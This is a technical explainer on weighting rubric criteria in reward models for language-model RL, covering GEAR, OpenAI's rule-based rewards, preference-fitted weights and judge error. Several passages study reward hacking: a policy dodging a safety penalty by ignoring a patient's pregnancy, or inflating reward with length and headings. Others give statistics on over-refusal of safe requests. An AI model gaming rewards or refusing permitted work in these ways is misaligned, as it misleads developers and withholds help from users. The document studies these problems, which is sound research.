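In the bicarbonate rubric, the dose (B) could be a strong prerequisite for the reason behind it (C), and the formula (A) could be a weak prerequisite for the calculation steps (D). Z would then get 0.2 for C and 0.6 for D, and Y would get 0.6 for D.

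| Reward | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no links | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Equal weights, links as above | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Equal weights, λ = 0 for both links | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Tree weights, links as above | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The links narrow Z's lead but don't put X first. Setting λ to 0, which Lv and colleagues call hard gating, makes all three responses tie, so they give GRPO no training signal. Because links change the verdicts and a tree changes the weights, a developer can use both, as in the bottom row.

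Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, running each method three times. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, built the graphs and judged the responses during training, and a larger model graded the trained policies. The table shows scores averaged over the three kinds of task.

| Policy | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
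| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The standard deviations between runs were below 1 point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It also remained when other models did the grading, and human raters preferred GEAR's responses in 72.9% of the comparisons that had a winner. Hard gating did worse than ignoring the links, probably because one wrong verdict on a parent removes all the credit that depends on it.

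Which criteria the graph links also matters. On the medical tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 56.7 with the flat sum, 55.8 with links between random criteria, and 60.4 with the real links but a single value of λ. The full method scored 62.9.

Lv and colleagues achieved slightly more than half of the improvement without building a graph, by rewriting each dependent criterion to include its condition and then using the flat sum. In the example, C would become "recommends a partial first dose and explains why it is partial". The rewritten criteria raised the averages to 69.9 and 70.4.

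Two people checked 180 links from the graphs and found 91.7% valid. Of the valid links, 87.3% had the right type, so about one in five of the links checked was either invalid or had the wrong type. Nobody measured how many links the model missed.

In Lv and colleagues' example of an activation link, if a response never mentions that the patient is pregnant, the parent scores 0 and the penalty for recommending an unsafe drug disappears. The policy could therefore avoid the penalty by ignoring the pregnancy, which is the more dangerous behavior. The link would be safer if the parent were a fact about the patient instead of something the response has to mention.

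GEAR can only reduce a child's credit when a parent fails, so it can't represent other relations between criteria. For example, if either of two treatments is acceptable, a response should get full credit for recommending one, but neither a weighted tree nor GEAR's graph can express this. The rubric writer has to combine the two alternatives into a single criterion.

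## Weights fitted to preference data

A developer can collect comparisons between whole responses and calculate the weights that best reproduce them. An expert who can't say whether the dose deserves 5 points or 10 may still be sure that X is a better answer than Z. Lists, tiers and trees, by contrast, all require a person or a language model to decide what each criterion is worth. Yang and colleagues also use comparisons, but they have a model compare criteria rather than whole responses.

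### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues fitted weights to teach OpenAI's chat models when and how to refuse a request. They started from a written policy that assigns one of three response types to each request. A request for bomb-making instructions calls for a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and states that the model can't help. A user who talks of suicide should get a soft refusal, which withholds methods but acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help. Safe requests call for compliance, even if they sound alarming, like a question about how to kill a Python process.

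Mu and colleagues use 21 propositions instead of criteria. Each is a yes-or-no statement, such as "Response contains a short apology." For each proposition, they record the probability the judge assigns to "yes" rather than a verdict of 0 or 1. These probabilities are the first kind of input, or feature, in the reward.

They also add five class features, which are the probabilities that a response is ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, or in breach of the content rules. They calculate each class probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescale the five results to add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that an ideal refusal needs only an apology (probability 0.9), a statement of inability (0.95) and no judgmental language (0.8). The product is 0.68 before rescaling. If the apology were missing, the product would be close to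 0, so the class features limit how much the other propositions can make up for a missing one, which separate propositions can't do.

An apology that suits a hard refusal is out of place in an answer to a safe question, so each response type has its own features. Hard refusals use 15 propositions, soft refusals 18 and compliance 13. With the class features, that makes 20, 23 and 18. The total reward is

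R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight, and R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone.

### Ranked responses without annotators

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues need responses with a known ranking. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they instruct a model to write four responses with particular traits. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the set contains one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. Automated filters check each response for the intended traits, and the model generates another if any are missing.

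The policy determines the order, so nobody has to rank the responses and annotators' tastes stay out of the weights. Mu and colleagues had seen this problem in an earlier experiment, where some annotators favored responses that gave a US hotline number when answering self-harm requests, though the number is useless to people elsewhere. However, the weights can only be as good as the written policy.

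The fit minimizes a hinge loss:

L(w) = (1/|D|) Σ max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The sum runs over all pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one ranks above the other, and |D| is the size of the dataset. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the higher-ranked response scores at least 1 point higher than the other (the margin). Otherwise, the loss grows in proportion to how far the difference falls short of the margin. With about 20 weights to fit, about 300 prompts per response type are enough, and the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

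Mu and colleagues then test the reward in an outer loop before any reinforcement learning. On held-out prompts, they count how often another response outscores the ideal one. With their largest judge, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. With the smallest judge, the rates were 5.2%, 23.2% and 32.7%. If the error rate is too high, the developer can add features or replace the sum with a non-linear model, then fit again.

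### One fitting step

The bicarbonate question shows how the hinge loss affects individual weights. Without the helpfulness score, and with every weight starting at 1, X scores 2 and Z scores 4. If an expert prefers X to Z, the loss is max(0, 1 + 4 − 2) = 3.

Gradient descent changes each weight by a step size, here 0.5, times the verdict on X minus the verdict on Z.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
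|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on X minus verdict on Z | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

X now scores 3 and Z scores 2. The loss is max(0, 1 + 2 − 3) = 0, so the fit stops. Y, which the expert never saw, scores 1.5. With these weights, GRPO would give X an advantage of +1.34, Y −1.07 and Z −0.27.

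A single comparison contains little information about individual criteria. The expert may have preferred X purely for its dose (B), but the weight of the formula (A) rises just as much. The expert may also value the reason for a partial dose (C), but its weight falls as far as that of the remark about severity (E). A second comparison, between Z and Y, could correct this. They differ only in C, so if the expert prefers Z, the next step raises the weight of C alone. Fitted weights therefore depend on having enough pairs that differ in only a few criteria.

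### Scaling the rules against the helpfulness score

Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged only when the weighted sum is the whole reward. Mu and colleagues add the weighted sum to a separate helpfulness score, so the same change makes the rules count ten times as much relative to helpfulness.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores bomb-making instructions 3 points above a polite refusal. If the rules give the refusal only a 2-point advantage, the instructions still score 1 point higher overall. If the rules were ten times as strong, the refusal would score 17 points higher, but a mistake by the judge about a safe request could then outweigh any difference in helpfulness. The hinge loss reaches zero when the rules give the refusal a 4-point advantage, just enough to offset the 3-point helpfulness gap and leave a margin of 1. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior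 with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the aim as enforcing the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary.

Mu and colleagues tested the effect of scale by replacing the fitted weights with hand-set ones for the five classes, from 1 for ideal to −1 for forbidden content. They trained one medium-sized model with these weights and another with weights ten times as large. (The appendix with these results appears to have swapped the headings for safety and over-refusal. The table below follows the main text.)

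| Training reward | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| With hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| With hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| With fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

The small hand-set weights prevented most forbidden content but did not change the style of refusals. Multiplying them by 10 improved the style but also led to more refusals of safe requests. One possible reason is that larger weights make errors in the prompt labels more harmful. An automated system labeled the training prompts by response type, and human labelers disagreed with about a tenth of its hard-refusal labels.

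Fitted weights gave the best balance between safety and non-refusal, but only by a small margin. Their F1 score, the harmonic mean of the safety and non-refusal percentages, was 94.1, compared with 93.1 and 92.9 for the hand-set weights, with standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9. The hand-set version also dropped the separate propositions, so the weights were not the only difference. A developer who had guessed a sensible scale would have scored nearly as well on F1 but worse on refusal style.

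### Results and what followed

For the main experiment, Mu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization to train models comparable in size to GPT-4. The human-feedback model learned from annotators' ratings of responses to the same safety prompts. Researchers then judged the models' responses without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Model | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
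|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-feedback model was the safest, but it refused 15% of safe requests. Rule-based rewards avoided most of that over-refusal. Their lead of 1.3 over the helpfulness-only model is within the margin of error, since the test included only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal. The two differ more clearly on a set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users. As measured by the propositions themselves, 69% of the helpfulness-only model's responses were free of forbidden content, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards.

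Some of the over-refusal came from the makeup of the human data, not from the use of human feedback itself. The first model trained on that data refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts had included an example of a bad refusal, which was too few for the reward model to learn that refusing could be wrong. Mu and colleagues added refusals to the data before training the version in the table.

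Mu and colleagues also used the perfect responses from the synthetic data for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To separate the effect of this training from that of the rule-based reward, they compared medium-sized models. The share of responses free of forbidden content was 84.9% with neither, 89.2% with only the supervised training, and 94.5% with the full method. When they added the rules to the overcautious human-feedback reward, the share of safe requests that the model answered rose from 75% to 92%.

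OpenAI reports that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. The term's meaning has since changed, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, uses it for checks of format and answer correctness, an approach that became prominent with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Rubric methods moved from one list of rules to separate criteria for each question. This made weights harder to fit, because thousands of comparisons can inform the weight of "contains an apology" but not of a criterion that applies to a single patient. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) addresses this problem for coding agents by collecting many attempts at the same task. A model proposes the criteria and initial weights, and an optimizer then searches for weights that rank past attempts by how well they turned out. The method limits how many criteria can have a nonzero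 weight and adds noise to the judge's scores so that the weights don't depend on small errors.

### Hinge loss and Bradley–Terry

Most later work fits weights with a Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives the probability that people prefer one response to another:

P(X preferred to Z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_X − R_Z)))

Fitting finds the weights that make the observed preferences most probable. For a rubric, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the verdicts on the two responses.

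In the bicarbonate example, with all weights at 1, R_X − R_Z is −2 and the model gives X a 12% chance of winning. One step of size 0.5 raises the weights of A and B to 1.44 and lowers those of C through F to 0.56, nearly the same as the hinge step. X's chance of winning rises to 66%. Unlike the hinge loss, the Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so if every comparison favors X, each further step widens the gap and the weights grow without limit. Developers therefore add L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

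The two losses also differ when people disagree. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when X leads by ln 3 (about 1.1) if three of four experts prefer X, and by ln 9 (about 2.2) if nine of ten do. The hinge loss is lowest at a lead of 1 in both cases. Bradley–Terry weights thus reflect how strongly people agree, which is useful with human preferences. Mu and colleagues used responses with a fixed order, so they had no disagreement to measure and a hinge loss was enough.

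*ENCORE* (2025) shows that, under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient for a rule's weight adds up the differences between the rule's scores on the two responses in each pair. Pairs that the model currently gets wrong count more. If the scores are unrelated to people's preferences, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the rule gets almost no weight, whereas equal weighting would count it as much as any other rule.

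*PReMISE* (2026) measures how even a fitted model's weights are. It divides the absolute value of each weight by the total of the absolute values, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and divides that by log K, where K is the number of criteria. Equal weights score 1, and a single criterion with all the weight scores 0. The weights after the hinge step above score 0.94, so they are still close to equal even though they reversed the order of X and Z.

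Neither loss guarantees that a weighted sum can represent what people want. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that real preferences may not have the structure Bradley–Terry assumes, and that it is then unclear what the fit recovers. For example, an expert might value an explanation only if the response also gives a dose. No single weight for C can express that, so the fitted weight is a compromise that depends on how many of the pairs included a dose.

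### A fit to users' own preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information about the user, and the other did not. A language model proposed criteria from the training comparisons, typically 12, and a regularized logistic regression fitted their weights.

The fitted weights predicted new participants' preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, on 291 pairs with a clear preference. A language model that was given the same criteria but had to weigh them itself reached 59.6%. The gap is far too large to be chance, and it conflicts with the finding of Gunjal and colleagues that a judge's overall score works better than a weighted sum. But they set their weights by hand, and they measured trained policies instead of predicted preferences. The training sets here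 were also large enough for fitting weights, with about 19 pairs per criterion, near the top of the 15 to 20 that Dawes recommended.

The largest weights, however, went to presentation. On a standardized scale, the number of headings had a weight of 0.65 and relative length 0.57, compared with 0.39 for the relevance of the stored information and −0.20 for unwarranted assumptions about the user. Nobody has trained a policy on these weights, but if they were used in GRPO, presentation would count for even more. The relevance feature compares the stored information with the query and ignores the response, so it would be the same for every response in a rollout group and cancel out. The policy could then raise its reward most easily by writing longer answers with more headings.

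People's choices were also unstable. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they favored the same answer in 68% of all comparisons and in 74% of those where they had first reported a strong preference. The fitted model therefore predicts people's strong preferences about as well as they repeat them.

### Ways in which fitted weights mislead

Criteria that always occur together are hard to separate. X satisfies both A and B and Z satisfies neither, so comparing them determines only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.5 and 1.5 fit the comparison as well as 3 and 0, or 0 and 3. A new response that gives the formula and a full explanation but no dose satisfies A and C to F. If C to F each have a weight of 0.5, this response scores 3.5, 5 or 2 under the three splits, while X always scores 3. Weights that fit the data equally well can therefore rank a response that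 omits the dose above or below X. Regularization favors the even split for mathematical convenience rather than for any medical reason.

Coefficients also depend on who scores the criteria. *JudgeProfile* (2026) predicted the verdicts of 19 judge models from 87 attributes of the responses. The average coefficient for harmfulness was −5.71 when the input was each judge's own reading of the attributes and −2.54 when it was the majority reading of all 19 judges, even though the verdicts were the same in both fits. The paper warns that correlated attributes and regularization also affect the coefficients, so a developer shouldn't read them as direct measures of importance.

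A fit can even give a negative weight to a good quality. Suppose a helpfulness model prefers Z to X by 5 points because Z explains more, and the expert still prefers X. Starting again from weights of 1, the fit now takes three steps of 0.5 to bring the hinge loss to zero. A and B end at 2.5, and C to F end at −0.5. The policy would then lose rule-based reward for explaining anything, because the rules have to cancel out a bias in the helpfulness model. Restricting the weights to positive values prevents this. Fan and colleagues restrict their learned weights this way, and the next section compares those weights with equal and official ones. But the restriction also prevents a criterion that describes a real fault from getting the negative weight it should have.

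Annotators' biases can enter the weights without anyone noticing. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a language model to write rubrics, rewarding it when a judge using its rubric agreed with a reward model trained on human preferences. For a reward model trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the rubrics put concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, above accuracy, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. They also favored accepting the user's premise over questioning it. Rubrics for a reward model trained on preferences from experts in OpenAI's policies gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. In another domain, a reward model scored a better-looking web page higher even though some of its buttons didn't work.

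The expert-based rubrics of Sodhi and colleagues also changed form during training. Midway through, one rubric gave 30% of the weight to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy and 5% to safety. Later rubrics dropped most explicit weights and let the judge balance the criteria, and they agreed better with the reward model. So explicit weights may not be the best form for a rubric meant to reproduce preferences, at least with a capable judge.

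Finally, training produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. Neither X nor Z mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection, so the fit never changed G's weight from its starting value of 1. Regularization would pull the weight of any criterion on which no pair differs towards 0. If the policy later starts to write responses that differ in G, one of the most important safety points in the rubric will have an arbitrary weight in the reward. Similarly, if every response in the comparisons is polite, the comparisons provide no evidence for rewarding politeness, and nothing stops the policy from becoming rude.

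Fresh comparisons can be used to update a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares responses during training and adds criteria for errors or qualities that the original rubric missed. This raised scores by up to 8 points over training on human-written rubrics alone. A related reason to update rubrics, given in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), is that the criteria of a fixed rubric saturate as the policy improves.

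### Generators that write criteria and weights together

Developers can also use preference data to train a rubric generator, a model that reads a question and writes the criteria and weights together. Its training reward depends on whether the rubric's ranking of responses matches the preference data. Preferences about thousands of questions can then shape the weights for a new one, which isn't possible when weights are fitted separately for each question.

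In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a generator that writes weighted rubrics for long research reports. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, and three experts judged each pair. Both reports in a pair had passed a quality filter, so that the generator would have to learn fine distinctions. A judge rates each report from 1 to 10 on every criterion in the rubric, and the weighted average is the report's score. The generator's reward is +1 if the preferred report scores higher and −1 otherwise. The reward also increases when another model rates the rubric as coherent and complete, and drops by one point if the format is invalid.

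| Source of the rubric | Preferences predicted correctly | Score of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria written by humans | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, from instructions alone | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The last column gives scores on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports. The policy scored 41.8 before this training. Rubrics from the preference-trained generator raised the score by 7.5 points, while the other rubrics raised it by less than 2. The gain is surprisingly large, given that the generator predicted preferences only 5 points better than GPT-5. But Lv, Zhou and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained on the same criteria with equal weights, so the improvement could come entirely from better criteria.

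The practical ceiling on accuracy is higher than the 71.4% they propose, which is the rate at which two experts agreed. The correct answer for each pair was the majority vote of three experts. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and two of the three were in the majority on the rest, so a typical expert matched the majority 57.8% + (2/3 × 42.2%) = 86% of the time, counting the expert's own vote. Generators probably still have considerable room to improve.

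Other generators use different measures of success. *Co-ReAct* (2026), which writes weighted criteria for an agent's next action, rewards rubrics according to how well their ranking of several actions correlates with an expert ranking. A ranking of several actions provides more information than a single pair does.

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Huang, Han and colleagues tested the weights separately from the criteria. Their system, CARE, trains models to give emotional support. At each turn of a conversation, a generator writes criteria for three qualities: understanding the user's situation (cognitive empathy), validating the user's feelings (affective empathy) and helping the user move forward (proactive empathy). At each turn it also gives each quality a weight, and the three weights add up to 1. The criteria within a quality count equally,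 so each rubric is a two-level tree with weighted branches.

The generator first learns from 1,500 example rubrics and then from 2,800 human preferences. Its reward for a rubric is mainly

Σ w_d × (average over the criteria of tanh((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ))

where w_d is the weight of quality d, s⁺ and s⁻ are the judge's scores for the preferred and the other response on a criterion, and τ is a constant. The tanh function keeps each term between −1 and 1, so one extreme score can't dominate. A smaller term rewards the generator for giving the most weight to the quality that is most prominent in the preferred response.

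Huang and colleagues then trained policies on several versions of the rubric and tested them in conversations with simulated users. The full version scored 91.4 out of 100. The score was 64.2 with the same generated criteria but weights fixed at one third each, and 41.6 with the generated weights but a fixed list of criteria. The 27-point gain from the weights is far larger than any that Yang and colleagues found over equal weights. Unequal weights may matter more here because a user's needs change over a conversation, and an early mistake can affect every later turn. However, the result comes from one benchmark with simulated users, so the ablation needs repeating in other domains before anyone expects gains of this size.

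Before preference training, the generator gave cognitive empathy the largest average weight at every turn. Afterwards, it gave affective empathy the largest average weight until about the eighth turn, when cognitive empathy overtook it. On 166 held-out pairs, the share in which the preferred response scored higher rose from 47.6% to 59.4%. The share in which it scored lower hardly changed, going from 28.3% to 29.1%, so the generator got no better at avoiding wrong rankings. The improvement came from pairs that had previously tied, and having fewer ties is useful in GRPO.

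The main reward also favors concentrating the weights. Suppose the preferred response is ahead by 0.6 on affective empathy and 0.2 on cognitive empathy, and behind by 0.1 on proactive empathy. Equal weights give the generator a reward of about 0.23, while putting all the weight on affective empathy gives it 0.6. The generator writes the rubric without seeing the responses, but it can learn which quality usually separates them in similar conversations, which may not be the quality that matters most. If nearly all the responses in the data avoid dangerous advice, a safety criterion separates few pairs and gets little weight, however important it is. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) draws the same distinction for its own preference-trained generator, and measures how faithful the rubrics are to the task separately from how well they tell two responses apart.

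## How judge errors change a weight's influence

A weight multiplies the judge's verdict, which can be wrong. If the judge passes many responses that fail a criterion, those responses also receive the weight, so satisfying the criterion gives a response a smaller advantage than it would with an accurate judge. Fan and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call reward gain.

### Reward gain

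A criterion's reward gain is the judge's average score on responses that satisfy the criterion, minus its average score on responses that don't. With yes-or-no verdicts, a perfect judge has a gain of 1 on every criterion and a judge that guesses has a gain of 0. Fan and colleagues write the judge's score on criterion k as

Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

where Yₖ is 1 if the response truly satisfies the criterion and 0 if not, aₖ is the average score of failing responses, and Δₖ is the gain. The residual εₖ is the difference between this particular score and the average for responses of its kind. Multiplying by the weight shows that true satisfaction enters the reward with a coefficient of wₖΔₖ, the weight times the gain. The term wₖaₖ is the same for every response, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

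In the bicarbonate rubric, item B is the dose and item C is the reason for a partial dose. A dose is easy to find, so the judge might pass 95% of the responses that satisfy B and 5% of those that don't, a gain of 0.90. C is vaguer, so the judge might pass 90% of the responses that explain the partial dose but also 60% of those that don't, a gain of 0.30. With equal weights, B would then have three times the influence of C.

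X has the dose and Z has the reason, so a perfect judge would give them the same score on these two criteria. This judge gives X an average of 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 and Z an average of 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95. If the rubric's author doubles the weight of C to make the explanation matter more than the dose, X still leads by 2.15 to 1.85. C would need a weight above 3 to count for more than B.

If the judge had the same gain on every criterion, its errors would shrink all the effective weights by the same factor and leave the average order of the responses unchanged. When the gains differ, the written weights no longer reflect the relative influence of the criteria.

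### Gains of real judges

For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the judge passes responses that satisfy a criterion and how often it fails responses that don't. This formula can convert published accuracy figures into gains. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on research reports and coding agents' work. For the coding agents, "task" criteria check the outcome the user requested, and "tools" criteria check how the agent used its tools.

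| Judge | Balanced accuracy, task | Balanced accuracy, tools | Gain, task | Gain, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 89.7% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 72.1% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 59.2% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.8% | 72.0% | 0.14 | 0.44 |

With equal weights, a typical task criterion would have about three times the influence of a typical tools criterion if GPT-OSS-20B were the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge, that ratio would be roughly reversed. Switching judges can therefore change a rubric's priorities even if its weights stay the same.

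These are averages over many criteria, and single criteria probably differ more. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges can tell whether responses follow instructions. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on easy items and 56.0% on hard ones, where four judge models had persistently disagreed. The corresponding gains are 0.69 and 0.12. On one category of hard items, its balanced accuracy was 48.5%, which gives a gain slightly below zero, so adding weight to such criteria would not help.

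The same gain, J, appears in work on training with a single yes-or-no reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO, the expected advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is negative, training pushes the policy toward bad responses.

### Three parts of a reward difference

Fan and colleagues use the gains to explain why a judge ranks some pairs of responses wrongly. With K equally weighted criteria, they split the difference between the rewards of responses i and j into a base signal, a gain imbalance and a residual:

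Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K + (1/K) Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ) + (1/K) Σ (εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ)

Sᵢ is the number of criteria that response i truly satisfies, and Δ̄ is the average gain. The first term, the base signal, is the difference that would remain if the judge had the average gain on every criterion. The second term compares the gains on criteria that only i satisfies with those on criteria that only j satisfies. The last term collects the judge's deviations from its averages.

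If we add criterion F, about using the patient's own data, to the two-criterion example, and its gain is also 0.30, the average gain becomes 0.50. Z satisfies C and F, and X satisfies only B.

| Part | Z's reward minus X's |
|---|---|
| Base signal | 0.50 × (2 − 1)/3 = +0.17 |
| Gain imbalance | (−0.20 − 0.20 − 0.40)/3 = −0.27 |
| Average difference | −0.10 |

Z satisfies more criteria, but X scores higher on average. In any one grading, the residual can still put Z ahead. If the judge gets all six verdicts right, Z leads by 0.33, so the residual is +0.43.

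Fan and colleagues count X's lead as an error because they define the true ranking by the number of satisfied criteria. A doctor might prefer to see X ranked first, since X is the response with the dose. Gain imbalance does no harm when the judge is most accurate on the criteria that matter most.

A test of the analysis used PointRubric, a dataset from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Each question has six criteria and four responses. The judge's score was a continuous value, the log-probability of answering "Yes" minus that of "No". With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the better response scored higher in 99.0% of the pairs where the gain imbalance favored it and in 86.4% of the pairs where the imbalance worked against it. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 98.1% and 94.3%.

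### Why equalizing the gains backfires

The obvious remedy is to subtract aₖ from each score and divide by the gain, so that satisfying responses average 1 and failing ones average 0 on every criterion. Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have during training. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the rewards ordered every pair of responses correctly, before and after equalizing. RubricHub-6 is a second dataset, with 16 criteria and six responses per question.

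| Judge | Dataset | Continuous scores | Yes-or-no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30 → 70.26 | 31.41 → 30.70 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87 → 12.39 | 2.30 → 3.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89 → 79.14 | 62.83 → 62.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99 → 21.95 | 17.17 → 17.88 |

Equalizing made the continuous scores less accurate in all four settings because it also divides the residuals by the gain. In the two-criterion example, it multiplies the verdict on B by 1.1 and the verdict on C by 3.3. The judge makes many mistakes about C, and each one then moves the reward three times as far as a mistake about B.

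Suppose one response satisfies both B and C, another satisfies neither, and the judge's mistakes are independent. With equal weights, the worse response scores higher 0.7% of the time, and equalizing raises this to 6.1%. Equalizing also cuts ties from 11.0% to 5.5%, so the better response scores strictly higher about 88% of the time either way. This may be why equalizing hardly changed the results for yes-or-no verdicts. Fan and colleagues count a tie as a failure, so fewer ties can make up for more reversals. Continuous scores seldom tie, so they have less to gain from this.

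A low gain is therefore a poor reason to raise a criterion's weight, because a higher weight also amplifies the judge's errors. Rewording C to name the reason a response must give would probably help more, since it could reduce those errors.

### Equal, official and learned weights

Fan and colleagues also compared three sets of weights on 521 PointRubric questions. The official weights are 3 for each of the two "hard" criteria, which state mandatory requirements, and 1 for each of the four "soft" criteria, which concern quality.

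The learned weights come from a neural network with 609 parameters. It takes the judge's scores for all the responses to a question, along with each criterion's type, and outputs a positive weight for each criterion. Fan and colleagues trained it on 417 other questions with the hinge loss that Mu and colleagues used for rule-based rewards.

The next table gives the percentage of questions whose responses were all ranked correctly. Each row is a different way of converting the judge's scores before adding them. "Ordinal" keeps only how the responses compare with one another on each criterion, and "clipped" is Fan and colleagues' method, described below.

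| Judge | Form of the scores | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Continuous | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 |
| | Yes or no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 |
| | Probability of "Yes" | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 |
| | Ordinal | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 |
| | Clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Continuous | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| | Yes or no | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| | Probability of "Yes" | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
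| | Ordinal | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| | Clipped | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

Compared with equal weights, official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. Learned weights raised accuracy in nine settings and lowered it in one, by a single question.

According to the supplement, the true ranking in this comparison is the official total score, which uses the same weights of 3 and 1. Elsewhere in the paper, the true ranking counts satisfied criteria equally, which would put official weights at a disadvantage. Here, if the judge made no mistakes, official weights would score 100%, and equal weights would score lower whenever the two rankings differed. Despite this advantage, official weights averaged only 0.14 points more than equal weights. So even weights that are correct by definition can be of little use with an unreliable judge.

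The differences are small, however, with each of the four declines involving two to five questions. The choice of weights can also affect few comparisons in PointRubric, because one response to each question satisfies every criterion and another earns at most 3 of the 10 points. Equal and official weights can rank only closer pairs differently. For example, a response that misses one hard criterion satisfies five criteria for 7 points, while one that misses two soft criteria satisfies four for 8 points. The official weights did best with yes-or-no verdicts, the usual form in rubric training, where they added 1.3 and 1.7 points, perhaps partly by breaking ties.

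The learned weights beat the official ones in nine settings and tied in the tenth, even though the network was trained to reproduce the official ranking. This is probably because the network receives the judge's scores and can give less weight to criteria that the judge scores unreliably. The best weights for an unreliable judge thus differ from the best weights for a perfect one. The ten settings share the same questions, so their results are not independent. The method also needs labeled responses, and the labels here came from GPT-4o. When Xie and colleagues audited 100 responses by hand, their verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of the criteria, counting hard criteria three times.

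### Limiting extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' own remedy doesn't require labels. For each question, it divides all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. This prevents any single criterion from dominating a comparison just because the judge was unusually confident about it. With equal weights, the method raised the share of fully correct rankings from 75.3% to 77.2% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 37.0% to 42.1% for Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6.

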